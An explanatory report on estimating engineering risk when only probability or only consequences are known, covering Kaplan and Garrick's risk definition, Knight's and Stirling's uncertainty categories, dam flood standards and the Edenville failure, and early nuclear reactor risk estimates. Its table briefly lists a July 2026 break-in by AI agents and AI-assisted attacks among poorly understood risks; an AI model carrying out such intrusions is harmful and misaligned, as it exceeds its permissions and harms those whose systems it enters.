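# Estimating risk when only the probability or only the consequences of failure are known

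## Background: the two halves of a risk estimate

In engineering, risk has two halves: how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Ideally a safety standard rests on both, but engineers often know one half well and the other hardly at all. For example, they can work out which towns a collapsing dam would flood without knowing the yearly chance of the storm that would bring it down. Six engineering fields show how regulators have set standards anyway: dams, nuclear reactors, flight-control software, aviation security, power grids and the handling of samples from Mars. Four recent problems in artificial intelligence (AI) are harder because nobody knows either half well.

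### Three questions and a formula

A common starting point is a definition by two American engineering consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst lists every accident that comes to mind, calls each one a scenario, and writes a probability and a consequence beside it. The risk is the whole list:

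R = {(s₁, p₁, c₁), (s₂, p₂, c₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, cₙ)}

Here s stands for a scenario, p for its probability and c for its consequences, in deaths, money or some other stated unit.

A risk estimate without its probabilities describes a hazard, which Kaplan and Garrick define as a list of scenarios with their consequences only. In their example, the ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and a large liner, but the risk of crossing it is great in the rowboat and small on the liner. Risk estimates for dams, reactors, flight software and aviation security all started from a hazard in this sense. People could describe the accident and the harm but had no good estimate of its probability.

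Many fields shrink the list to a single number, the expected loss. The analyst multiplies each probability by its consequence and adds up the results:

Expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* explains that when probabilities are per year and consequences are in euros, risk is measured in euros per year. Suppose a chemical storage tank has a 1 in 10 chance each year of leaking, which would cost €20,000, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting, which would cost €5 million. Multiplying each probability by its cost gives €2,000 a year for leaks and €5,000 a year for bursts, so the expected loss is €7,000 a year.

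People have calculated averages of this kind since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is more recent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this meaning entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents, and is now the standard technical one in many disciplines.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, because multiplying the two makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. A burst contributes €5,000 a year to the tank's expected loss, and so would a €50,000 leak that happened one year in ten. The owner could pay for the leaks out of the maintenance budget, but one burst might close the firm. To show this difference, Kaplan and Garrick draw a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability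 of suffering at least that much. The expected loss is only the average of that curve, but it is still useful for seeing what goes wrong when half of the estimate is missing.

### When one half is missing

Suppose the owner knows that a burst would cost €5 million but knows nothing about its probability. A probability is between 0 and 1, so the expected loss from bursts is between zero and €5 million a year, assuming the tank can burst at most once a year. This range is too wide to guide a decision, because at the bottom any spending on prevention would be wasted, and at the top the owner should scrap the tank immediately. Even partial knowledge of the probability helps a good deal. If the owner can show that the yearly chance is below 1 in 100, the maximum expected loss falls from €5 million to €50,000 a year.

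If the owner instead knows that the chance of a burst is 1 in 1,000 a year but has no idea what a burst would cost, the expected annual loss is a thousandth of an unknown figure. If the damage is €5 million, the expected loss is €5,000 a year. If the tank stands above a city's drinking water and the damage is €5 billion, it is €5 million a year. The probability alone sets no upper limit on the expected loss. A limit has to come from facts about the accident, such as how many people live within its reach. Those facts are hard to get when the harm can spread, as a living organism can.

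A small probability is not reassuring by itself, which is easy to miss because people also use "risk" to mean the probability alone. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that the word can mean the probability that a system fails within a given time. A figure of 1 in 1,000 is a complete statement of the risk in that sense, but it is only one of the three answers that Kaplan and Garrick's definition requires.

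### Randomness and ignorance

A probability of failure can be unknown for two reasons. Part of the uncertainty comes from variation in the world, such as stronger winds in some years than in others or small differences in strength between steel beams. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty, or randomness. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, which comes from too little data or from oversimplified models. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that more data can reduce ignorance but not randomness.

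The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, imagined two men in front of an urn of red and black balls. One knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so he faces only randomness and puts the chance of drawing red at 75%. The other knows only that both colours are there, so he faces ignorance as well, and if he had to bet he would have to treat the two colours as equally likely. Counting the balls would remove his ignorance, but neither man could then predict which ball will come out next.

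Real structures involve both randomness and incomplete knowledge. Engineers estimate the wind load on a building from past measurements, for example, so their description of its randomness is partly guesswork. Li and colleagues work through a simple case in which a structure has an average strength of 50 and carries an average load of 20, in the same units, with standard deviations (the typical spread around the average) of 10 and 4. If both quantities follow the normal bell curve, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. That figure accounts only for randomness, because it treats the averages and standard deviations as exact when nobody knows them exactly. If the average strength is 45 instead of 50, the same formula gives about 1 in 100. The estimate should therefore be a range of failure probabilities, which is wider when the engineer knows less.

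Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory (due to chance) or epistemic (due to ignorance) depends partly on the modeller. According to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), modellers usually class an uncertainty as epistemic if they see a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if they don't. An engineer who has only a river gauge may treat next year's highest flood as purely aleatory, while a colleague with a good climate model may treat it as partly epistemic.

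Most of the uncertainty about the risks of advanced AI comes from ignorance. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often cannot examine the models. Developers also fit a model's billions of internal values to data rather than assembling it from parts they designed and understand, so they have no blueprint from which to predict what it will do. Touzet and colleagues expect this ignorance to last as long as developers build AI this way, although it could in principle shrink.

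### Knight's distinction and Stirling's scheme

Knight is better known for distinguishing between chances that people can measure and chances that they cannot. He proposed calling the measurable kind "risk" and reserving "uncertainty" for the other. In his example of measurable risk, some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so the producer treats the loss as a regular cost. Fire insurance also turns losses into a regular cost, by pooling many building owners. Knight argued that a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory cannot do this, because the decision is too unlike any other for anyone to estimate a probability by counting similar cases.

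Knight defines "risk" much more narrowly than Kaplan and Garrick do. In his sense, a dam with an unknown probability of failure poses uncertainty but no risk. Kaplan and Garrick's wider sense suits the ten cases better. They define risk as what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, whether or not all three are known yet.

Knight's distinction also concerns only probabilities. Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, added a second dimension, how well people know the outcomes. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) combines the two dimensions to give four conditions. He keeps Knight's terms when the outcomes are clear, calling the condition risk if the likelihoods are also clear and uncertainty if they are not. He uses "ambiguity" when only the outcomes are unclear, and reserves "ignorance" for when both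 the outcomes and the likelihoods are unclear.

Stirling did not classify the ten cases, but they fall into his scheme roughly as follows.

| | Outcomes fairly clear | Outcomes unclear or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods fairly clear** | *Risk*: none of the ten | *Ambiguity*: power grids; samples from Mars |
| **Likelihoods unclear** | *Uncertainty*: dams; nuclear reactors; flight-control software; aviation security | *Ignorance*: expert surveys of AI catastrophe; AI-assisted attacks; AI capability thresholds; the July 2026 break-in by AI agents |

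The empty cell is where ordinary risk calculation works best. Stirling's examples in an earlier article, *Keep it complex* (2010), were road-accident statistics, consumer products in normal use and the spread of familiar diseases.

The two cases under ambiguity fit only loosely. By ambiguity Stirling means that people disagree about which harms to count, how to measure them and how to weigh them, and such disagreements can persist even about events that have already happened. Engineers could estimate the harm from a large blackout, but the traditional standard for power grids leaves out the size of blackouts. The harm that samples from Mars could cause is unclear, but the probability is a limit that planners set for themselves rather than a measured chance.

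Ignorance is a strong word for the AI cases too, because people who study AI can name some of the outcomes they fear, and a few give numbers for both probability and consequences. Stirling illustrates ignorance with the damage to the ozone layer and with BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people. In those cases experts had not foreseen the mechanism of the harm, so they had nothing to assign a probability to. Stirling presents the scheme as an aid to thinking rather than a classification, and says that the four conditions usually occur together.

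### How well does anyone know a probability?

"Known" and "unknown" are matters of degree. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that people very rarely know a probability with certainty, and that the clear examples come from textbooks, such as dice that everyone agrees to treat as fair. Knight had also conceded that there are "all gradations" between a large, uniform group of insured lives and a judgement without any precedent, and he doubted that either extreme ever occurs in pure form.

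The quality of a probability estimate depends mostly on the evidence for it. Long records are the best evidence, but even they require judgement, because someone has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of estimating how often the turbine at a particular power station will shut itself down. The most relevant evidence is the station's own record, which covers only a few years. Similar turbines at other stations provide more data, though it is less relevant. An analyst can combine the two using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

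If an accident has never happened, there is no record of it, but an analyst can estimate its probability with a model. Probabilistic risk assessment, for example, breaks the accident into steps and gives each step a probability. The estimate depends on the model as well as the data.

With a new technology, even the steps may have no history. In *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, a paper on synthetic biology, Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018) observe that the first probabilities for a novel product have to rest on opinion and belief, usually gathered from experts by a formal procedure. Whether such numbers count as probabilities is an old dispute. For Kaplan and Garrick, a probability measures a state of knowledge. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000.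 On this view, a shortage of data is a reason to use probability rather than an objection to using it.

Stirling replies that in some situations nobody has a firm basis for any single figure, and that stating one anyway is a pretence. He quotes the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti as saying that probabilities "do not exist". The quotation fits his argument a little awkwardly, because de Finetti held that probability exists only as a person's degree of belief, which is close to Kaplan and Garrick's own view. Stirling's position is also closer to theirs than it sounds, because Kaplan and Garrick do not insist on a single figure. Where the frequency of an accident is doubtful, they spread their confidence over a range of possible frequencies and report the whole range. The two sides still disagree about whether even that range has any basis when the only evidence is opinion.

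### How well does anyone know a consequence?

An estimate of consequences describes only the failure that the analyst chose to assume, so it is less certain than it looks. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the term "pipe break" covers a range of failures, from a crack to a complete rupture, each with its own damage. When people say the consequences are known, they usually mean that someone has picked one possible failure and worked out the harm from it.

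An estimate of consequences also depends on what counts as harm. Deaths and damaged property cannot be added together until somebody decides how to weigh one against the other, and reasonable people decide differently. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling compared 63 studies of what different energy technologies cost society through their effects on health and the environment. Many of the studies gave a narrow range of error or none, but their results differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies.

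Critics of the Reactor Safety Study said they were less worried by the accidents it covered than by those it had missed. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add a line labelled "other" to the list of accidents. They treat its frequency like any other, which can be estimated by applying Bayes' theorem to the evidence that no such accident has occurred in all the years of operation so far. They offer no similar method for estimating the damage such an accident would cause.

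## Dams: designing for the largest possible flood

Engineers estimate the harm from a dam failure by assuming a breach, tracing the water down the valley and counting the houses in its way. They have much more trouble estimating the yearly chance of a storm that would break the dam, because rainfall records cover decades, or a century or two at most, and such a storm may come less often than once in 10,000 years.

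Suppose the chance of such a storm is 1 in 10,000 each year. A hundred years of records then have a 99% chance of containing none. If the yearly chance is 1 in a million, that figure rises to 99.99%. An engineer who finds no such storm in the records has therefore learned almost nothing about which yearly chance is right, although one is a hundred times the other.

American regulators ranked dams by the harm their failure would do, and required those in the highest rank to withstand the largest flood the regulators believed possible. This is called worst-case design, which means building for the worst event that seems possible without stating its probability.

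### Ranking dams by what lies below them

US regulators put each dam in one of three hazard classes. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a review for the federal government, a dam is "high hazard" if its failure or misoperation would probably kill people. It is "significant hazard" if failure or misoperation probably wouldn't kill anyone but could cause economic loss, harm the environment or disrupt essential services. The rest are "low hazard". This use of "hazard" is close to Kaplan and Garrick's, which covers consequences but not probabilities.

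The definitions leave out the condition of the dam, so a sound new dam and a deteriorating old one above the same town belong in the same class. An unchanged dam can also move up a class when people build houses in the valley below. Engineers call this "hazard creep". The National Academies count 16,564 high-hazard dams, about 18% of the national inventory. Two reports from 2012 put the number at about 11,000 and 14,000, though better data may explain part of the increase.

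The hazard class helps determine how large a flood the dam must be able to pass. Many states require high-hazard dams to pass the flood from the largest rainfall considered possible. Some accept a fraction of that rainfall, and a few, including Washington, Colorado and California, use rainfall probabilities instead.

### How engineers estimate the largest possible rainfall

The probable maximum precipitation, or PMP, is the largest rainfall considered possible. The method for estimating it dates from a flood in March 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. Engineers planning flood defences for Ohio's Miami River needed to know how much worse a storm could get, and in the 1940s the US Weather Bureau turned their approach into a national procedure. Tarouilly and Tomlinson (2025) recount in *Probable Maximum Precipitation (PMP)* that the Bureau at first called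 the quantity "maximum possible precipitation" and changed "possible" to "probable" in the 1950s. The official US definition still describes a physical limit, the greatest depth of rain possible over an area of a given size, for a given duration, at a given place and time of year.

The procedure begins with a storm catalogue, a list of the heaviest storms on record and how much rain each one dropped. Few of these storms passed over an official rain gauge, so after a big flood surveyors went from farm to farm looking for open containers that had stood outside. They calculated the rainfall by dividing the volume of water in each container by the area of its opening. Surveyors used a mason jar to measure a world record of 780 mm in four and a half hours from a storm near Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942. They tended to investigate storms that had killed people or wrecked railways, so the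 catalogue probably misses many that fell on empty country. The surveys also became rarer as the federal dam-building programme wound down.

The next step is transposition, or moving a storm on the map. If a storm struck one valley, a similar storm could presumably strike another valley with a similar climate, so engineers can make up for short records by borrowing storms from a wide region. A meteorologist has to judge how far each storm could have travelled. Federal estimates assume the Smethport storm could occur anywhere in a band about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York, but not east of the Appalachians. The National Academies call this boundary plausible but find no compelling scientific argument for it. Several eastern states have recently produced estimates 20% to 60% below the federal ones, largely because their consultants put tighter limits on where Smethport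 and a few other storms could occur.

Analysts then ask how much more rain the storm would have dropped if the air had been as moist as it can get. This step is called moisture maximization. They estimate the total water vapour in the column of air that fed the storm, usually from the dew point near the ground, and compare it with the most that the air at that place and season could hold:

Moisture factor = maximum water vapour ÷ water vapour in the actual storm

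If the column held the equivalent of 50 mm of water and could have held 65 mm, the factor is 1.3, and a storm that dropped 500 mm becomes one that drops 650 mm. Analysts leave the storm's winds unchanged because they assume that the worst storms in the catalogue already had winds about as effective as nature can produce. They also assume that rainfall rises in proportion to moisture. Recent research contradicts the second assumption for short storms, where an hour's rainfall seems to rise 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the moisture does. This matters because half of the high-hazard dams have watersheds smaller than 20 square kilometres, where short, intense storms do the most damage. Analysts also cap the factor at 1.5 to avoid overcorrecting, but the National Academies found no clear justification for that number.

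The last adjustments fit the storm to its new location. One factor corrects for how much moisture can reach the new site. Another corrects for terrain, because mountains force air upwards and wring more rain out of it. In recent studies the terrain factor is a simple ratio:

Terrain factor = 100-year rainfall at the new site ÷ 100-year rainfall at the old site

The 100-year rainfall is the depth that has a 1 in 100 chance of being reached or passed in any year. If the site moisture factor is 0.9 and the terrain factor is 1.2, the 650 mm becomes 650 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 702 mm. Nobody has rigorously tested whether the ratio for a 100-year storm also holds for a far rarer one. That looks doubtful in the upper Ohio Valley, because the 100-year rainfall over a few hours is lower than in the surrounding country but the PMP is higher.

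Analysts repeat the calculation for every storm that could have reached the site and keep the largest result, often smoothing it against results for other areas and durations. They then use a model of the watershed to convert this rainfall into a river flow, called the probable maximum flood. Engineers size the spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past the dam, so that this flood does not flow over the top. Overtopping is especially dangerous because about 82% of high-hazard dams are earth embankments, which running water can wash away.

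### Does rainfall have a maximum?

The National Academies' 2024 review concluded that neither physics nor statistics has yet produced a compelling case for an upper bound on rainfall, the limit that probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is meant to estimate. Storms have also exceeded PMP estimates. In September 1983, a storm at Prescott, Arizona, dropped 1.14 times the PMP for one class of storm over six hours and 100 square kilometres, and breached several small dams.

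The estimates have also changed considerably, although they are meant to represent a physical limit. In the eastern United States they rose by 10% to 30% between 1947 and 1978. In Colorado and New Mexico, a 2018 study lowered some of them by as much as 62%. The World Meteorological Organization's 1986 manual described the resulting estimates as having "virtually no risk of being exceeded", but also stated that nobody had an objective way to assess their accuracy.

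If rainfall can exceed a PMP estimate, the estimate has an annual exceedance probability, which is the chance of heavier rainfall in any one year. Rough assessments put this probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, based on a limited number of studies, mostly of large watersheds in the western United States. Even estimates for a single place are very uncertain. At Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the average estimate is about 1 in 21,000, but the plausible values span a factor of nearly a thousand.

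It makes a large difference which end of the range is right. Assume that each of the country's roughly 16,000 high-hazard dams can just withstand its PMP and that any heavier rainfall destroys it. The expected number of failures is then:

- at 1 in 10,000: 16,000 × 0.0001 = 1.6 a year
- at 1 in 10 million: 16,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.0016 a year, or one every 625 years

The National Academies round the first figure to two catastrophic failures a year and think the public would probably not accept that rate. Assuming that a dam fails whenever rainfall exceeds the estimate could make the figure too high or too low, since some dams would survive slightly more rain and others would fail with much less because their spillways are too small. The failures would also cluster, since one storm can strike many dams. Rain over South Carolina in October 2015 broke 50 dams within days, most of them on small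 watersheds. Clustering does not change the long-run average, but it means that several quiet decades could pass even at the higher rate.

The committee recommended giving up the idea of a limit. Its new definition of PMP is the depth of rain that has "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" at a given place during a specified climate period. The definition specifies a climate period because a warmer atmosphere holds more moisture, which the old procedure usually doesn't account for. It doesn't give a number for the probability. The committee thought that number depended on how much risk society will accept, and asked federal and state agencies to choose it, possibly with different figures for different places and sizes of storm.

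### Worst-case design as a decision rule

Worst-case design follows a rule that decision theorists call maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Suppose an owner can enlarge a spillway for $10 million, and that otherwise the largest possible flood would destroy the dam and do $500 million of damage. The worst outcome is a loss of $500 million if the owner does nothing and $10 million if the owner builds, so maximin favours building. An owner who wanted to minimise expected loss would need to know the chance of the flood, because building reduces expected loss only if that chance is above 2% over the life of the spillway.

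Maximin is attractive when engineers know the consequences of a failure but not its probability, because it uses only the consequences. Nuclear regulators reasoned in much the same way when they designed reactors around a chosen set of accidents, and the capability thresholds that AI developers have set for their models partly reflect the same reasoning.

However, maximin gives sensible advice only if rainfall has a physical upper limit, and the committee found no compelling case for assuming one. Without a limit, a big enough storm can overwhelm any spillway, so every design has the same worst outcome. An owner who applied maximin strictly would then choose the cheapest design, because spending more would not improve that outcome.

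Engineers design for a finite flood, which means accepting some chance of a larger one. Critics have objected since the 1960s that the word "maximum" hides this choice. For example, the "maximum" moisture in the moisture factor is often just the dew point with a 100-year return period or, for storms that come in off the sea, a sea temperature two standard deviations above average. Neither is a physical limit, and the two correspond to different probabilities. When the choice is hidden, protection can also vary widely without anyone deciding that it should. If the true probabilities of a larger flood range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, some towns have a thousand times more protection than others. Australian engineers have attached a probability to their PMP estimates since 1987.

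The National Academies themselves call PMP a successful standard, because failures caused by floods larger than the design flood are "exceedingly rare". This rarity is reasonable evidence that the typical probability is nearer the low end of the range. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the past half-century should have brought dozens of such failures among high-hazard dams, even allowing for there being fewer dams in earlier years. The evidence is weaker than the number of dams suggests, because neighbouring dams share the same storms. It also cannot distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million, since either would have produced almost no failures.

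The other defence is that the alternative has problems too. An earlier National Academies committee found many of the same flaws in 1994 but advised against immediate widespread changes, partly because it saw no clearly better method. Anyone who wants a probability for a 1-in-a-million storm has to extrapolate far beyond the data. The federal government's published rainfall frequencies stop at 1 in 1,000 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Research to Develop Guidance on Extreme Precipitation Frequency Estimates in Orographic Regions*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt by government scientists to estimate the frequency of much rarer storms in the Tennessee River valley. They applied two statistical methods to the same rainfall records, and one consistently gave a narrower range of uncertainty. They thought the wider range reflected the uncertainty better.

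Despite these difficulties, the main federal dam agencies have moved towards estimating probabilities over the past two decades. They estimate how often floods of each size occur, how likely the dam is to fail in each one, and what the consequences would be. They still use PMP to check whether the extreme end of the flood curve is reasonable and to design repairs. Under this approach, no single exceedance probability suits every dam, because a dam above a city needs a lower one than a dam above a few farms.

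### Edenville: a failure below the design flood

On 19 May 2020, Edenville Dam, an earth embankment in central Michigan, collapsed, and the water it released destroyed Sanford Dam downstream. Claims Journal's *Michigan 2020 Dam Failures Were ‘Preventable’* (2022) reported that the disaster destroyed 150 homes and caused more than $200 million in damage. About 10,000 people left their homes. No one died, because a cautious county emergency manager had begun the evacuation the night before.

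Regulators had worried for years that Edenville could not pass the probable maximum flood. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the dam for hydropower, required it to pass that flood in full, but according to the case study *Edenville Dam (Michigan, 2020)*, it could pass only 20% to 50% of it. A new spillway would have cost $5 million to $10 million, while Edenville and its three sister dams together brought in about $2 million a year before expenses. FERC revoked the licence in 2018, which cut the owner's income but left the dam standing. The dam then came under a state regulator with a lower standard, which required it to pass only the flood from half the probable maximum precipitation.

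*Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022), a study that FERC commissioned, estimated that rain as heavy as that of May 2020 falls once in 25 to 50 years. But the ground was saturated and in places partly frozen, so about 35% of the rain ran off, compared with 12% in a heavier storm in 1986. The runoff caused a flood of a size expected once in 100 to 200 years. The lake rose about 3 feet above its previous record and was still at least a foot below the top of the dam when a section of the embankment gave way in less than ten seconds.

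The most likely cause of the Edenville failure was static liquefaction, in which loose, waterlogged sand suddenly loses its strength and flows. The builders in the 1920s had apparently not compacted the sand as the specifications required, and they had made the slope too steep. The spillways could have handled the flood. If the embankment had held, the lake would have risen a few more inches and then gone down without overtopping the dam.

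A worst-case flood is only one of the ways a dam can fail, or in Kaplan and Garrick's terms, one scenario on the list. Engineers had checked the stability of the 6,000-foot embankment at only two places, neither in the part that failed. A flatter slope or a buttress there would probably have prevented the collapse, and the owners, who had already done similar work elsewhere on the dam, could have afforded it.

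The focus on an extreme flood also drew attention away from smaller ones. France and colleagues found that this was the main reason the engineers overlooked how much water a moderate storm could send into the lake. People involved with the dam believed that the spillways could pass about half of the probable maximum flood. They took this to mean that overtopping was very unlikely, because nobody had attached a probability to a flood of that size. A later analysis found that, because the spillway gates could not open fully, the chance of the lake rising above the embankment had been greater than 1 in 200 a year.

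A spillway that met the federal standard would have kept the lake at Edenville much lower and almost certainly prevented the failure, although the weak embankment would have remained. But the owners could not pay for full compliance, and the standard gave little guidance on how urgent a partial improvement was. France and colleagues recommend that when a spillway is too small to meet the standard, regulators use a quantitative estimate of the risk to decide how urgent the work is, and consider enlarging the spillway in stages.

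### How far the revision has got

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and climate agency, is responsible for replacing the old estimates. A law passed in December 2022, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gives it six years from the publication of the National Academies' report. NOAA's *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization* gives June 2030 as the date for the first new estimates, "if fully funded". NOAA plans to simulate many years of weather with detailed climate models and estimate rare rainfalls from the results. This would ease the shortage of records if the models simulate extreme storms accurately, so NOAA is first testing them against real storms.

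The project is still at an early stage. In October 2026, its leader, Mahoney (2026), reported in *Project Updates* that NOAA's new public library of extreme storms had grown to 40 cases and that the first sets of simulations should be complete by early to mid-2027. NOAA was still revising its draft plan for a working group to help develop the new definition. Mahoney does not mention the national guidance document that the law called for by June 2026. The infrastructure money that started the project was due to run out in September 2026, and some of the staff left then. National updates under the old method stopped in 1999, and the federal estimates for some regions are more than 60 years old.

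## Nuclear reactors: from a known worst accident to an estimated probability

American nuclear regulators started out much like dam engineers, with an estimate of the worst accident but not of its probability. They couldn't work out the probability by counting past failures, because there were hardly any power reactors in the 1950s. Over the next twenty years, engineers learned to calculate it from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Regulators now rely heavily on one result of this calculation, the core damage frequency, which is the estimated number of accidents that damage the reactor core per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Core damage frequency doesn't include the harm those accidents would do to the public, so today an estimate of the consequences is often missing.

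### The 1957 estimate and the cap on liability

In 1957 Congress was deciding how to insure the country's first private nuclear plants and wanted to know how much damage an accident could do. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned a study of the worst case for a typical reactor of the day. In the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), the reactor suddenly loses its cooling water, the emergency cooling fails, and so does the containment, the sealed building meant to hold in radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the estimated toll as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

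The AEC polled experts and guessed that the probability was about 1 in a million per reactor-year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, notes that the same number had come up in 1950. A committee worried about the government's reactors at Hanford, Washington, had said it would be reassured if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was 1 in a million, but nobody could.

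The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957, although Congress had no estimate of the probability of a reactor accident. The Act limited how much a plant's owner could owe after an accident. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*, private insurers originally pooled $60 million of coverage, the government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped liability at the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage estimated in WASH-740.

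The cap set a maximum loss for investors, which they could plan around without knowing the probability of an accident. It did not reduce that probability or the harm an accident would cause, and it left any damage above $560 million to the victims or to a future Congress.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) argues that the debate over capping liability shows that the industry doesn't trust its own low accident probabilities. If the probability were 1 in a million per reactor-year, an accident causing $7 billion of damage would mean an expected loss of only $7,000 a year per reactor, which any utility could have paid. But the demand for a cap is weak evidence about the probability, because an insurer may sensibly refuse to cover even a very unlikely claim if paying it would mean bankruptcy.

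In 2024 Congress extended the system to the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's role as regulator in the 1970s, puts the insurance pool at more than $16 billion in *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that critics call the system an unjustified subsidy because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of a potential accident, while supporters say it guarantees victims money that ordinary lawsuits might not deliver, or not as fast.

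### Design-basis accidents

The AEC still had to decide which reactors were safe enough to license. Its reviewers used design-basis accidents, imagined accidents that a plant must withstand without endangering the public. One was the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. The designers made pessimistic assumptions about each accident and added several layers of protection, the last of which was the containment. This was worst-case design, like designing a dam for the probable maximum flood.

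One weakness of the method, according to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, is that it treats frequent events the same way as rare, catastrophic ones. General Electric, which built reactors, complained in the 1960s that the AEC's chosen accidents also missed small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The company had a commercial reason to say so, because it wanted the AEC to relax its demands on containment in return for more reliable emergency cooling, but it turned out to be right about small mishaps.

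As long as experts were sure that the containment would hold, the probability of an accident hardly mattered. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that before 1966 "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". That year, experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that a molten core might burn through its steel vessel and breach the containment. They called this the "China syndrome", after a joke that the core would melt all the way down to China. From then on, Weinberg said, the industry had to argue that a severe accident was possible but so improbable that reactors were still safe. Nobody had a reliable way to show that the probability was that low.

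### Estimates that disagreed by a factor of trillions

The AEC had already tried to calculate the probability. In 1964 Congress's nuclear energy committee asked it to update WASH-740, and because reactors had grown, the new worst case was more severe, at about 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. To put these figures in context, the AEC hired Planning Research Corporation, which concluded from the short operating record that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years. In a country with 1,000 reactors, that could mean two major accidents a year. A short record without a disaster cannot support a much lower figure, however safe the reactors are.

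A second team used engineering judgement, some failure data and diagrams of the reactor's systems to estimate the probability of an accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Even the highest estimate implied an average of one accident per reactor every 100 million years. The two methods' estimates differed by a factor of between 200,000 and 20 trillion. The AEC's staff decided the estimates were useless, and the agency didn't publish the update.

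A similar dispute broke out in 1969 over the scram, the emergency shutdown that stops the nuclear reaction. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that a scram would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Every plant needed a scram about once a year after an ordinary fault, such as losing the water supply to its boilers. With 1,000 reactors, a scram could fail after such a fault about once a year. General Electric put the probability of failure at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called that figure "nonsense". Experts in three countries gave estimates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

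Epler had allowed for a single cause that disables several devices at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. One such defect had already disabled the scram relays at a West German reactor. Very low accident probabilities usually come from multiplying the failure rates of backup systems as if they failed independently. In Raju's example from 1966, General Electric estimated that each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years, and multiplied the three rates to get a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe each year.

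The scram dispute pushed the AEC's staff to set an informal target. The chance of a major accident should be no more than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, and any single type of accident should contribute no more than a tenth of that. Nobody could watch a plant run and tell whether it met the target. Even with 1,000 reactors, a type of accident with a chance of 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year would happen once in 10,000 years on average.

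### How fault trees and event trees work

Engineers needed a method that showed where the numbers came from. In 1962 Bell Labs developed the fault tree for the American ballistic missile programme. To build one, an analyst starts with a failure and works back through its possible causes to parts whose failure rates are known. An event tree starts with an initial fault and works forward through each safety system that might stop it. The following example uses both, with invented numbers.

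Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It then needs one of two diesel generators to keep its cooling pumps running. The fault tree for a single generator might say that it fails if its starting battery is flat (probability 0.012) or if fuel doesn't reach the engine (0.008). When either cause is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate if they are small:

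One generator fails = 0.012 + 0.008 = 0.02

The reactor loses all backup power only if both generators fail. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies:

Both generators fail = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

This result goes into the event tree:

- The grid fails (0.05 a year)
  - At least one generator starts (0.9996): no damage
  - Both generators fail (0.0004)
    - Operators restore power in time (0.9): no damage
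    - Operators do not restore power in time (0.1): core damage

Multiplying along the last path gives 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or one accident in 500,000 years. A full analysis has thousands of such paths, and the core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all those that end in core damage. Researchers now model AI-assisted attacks in a similar way.

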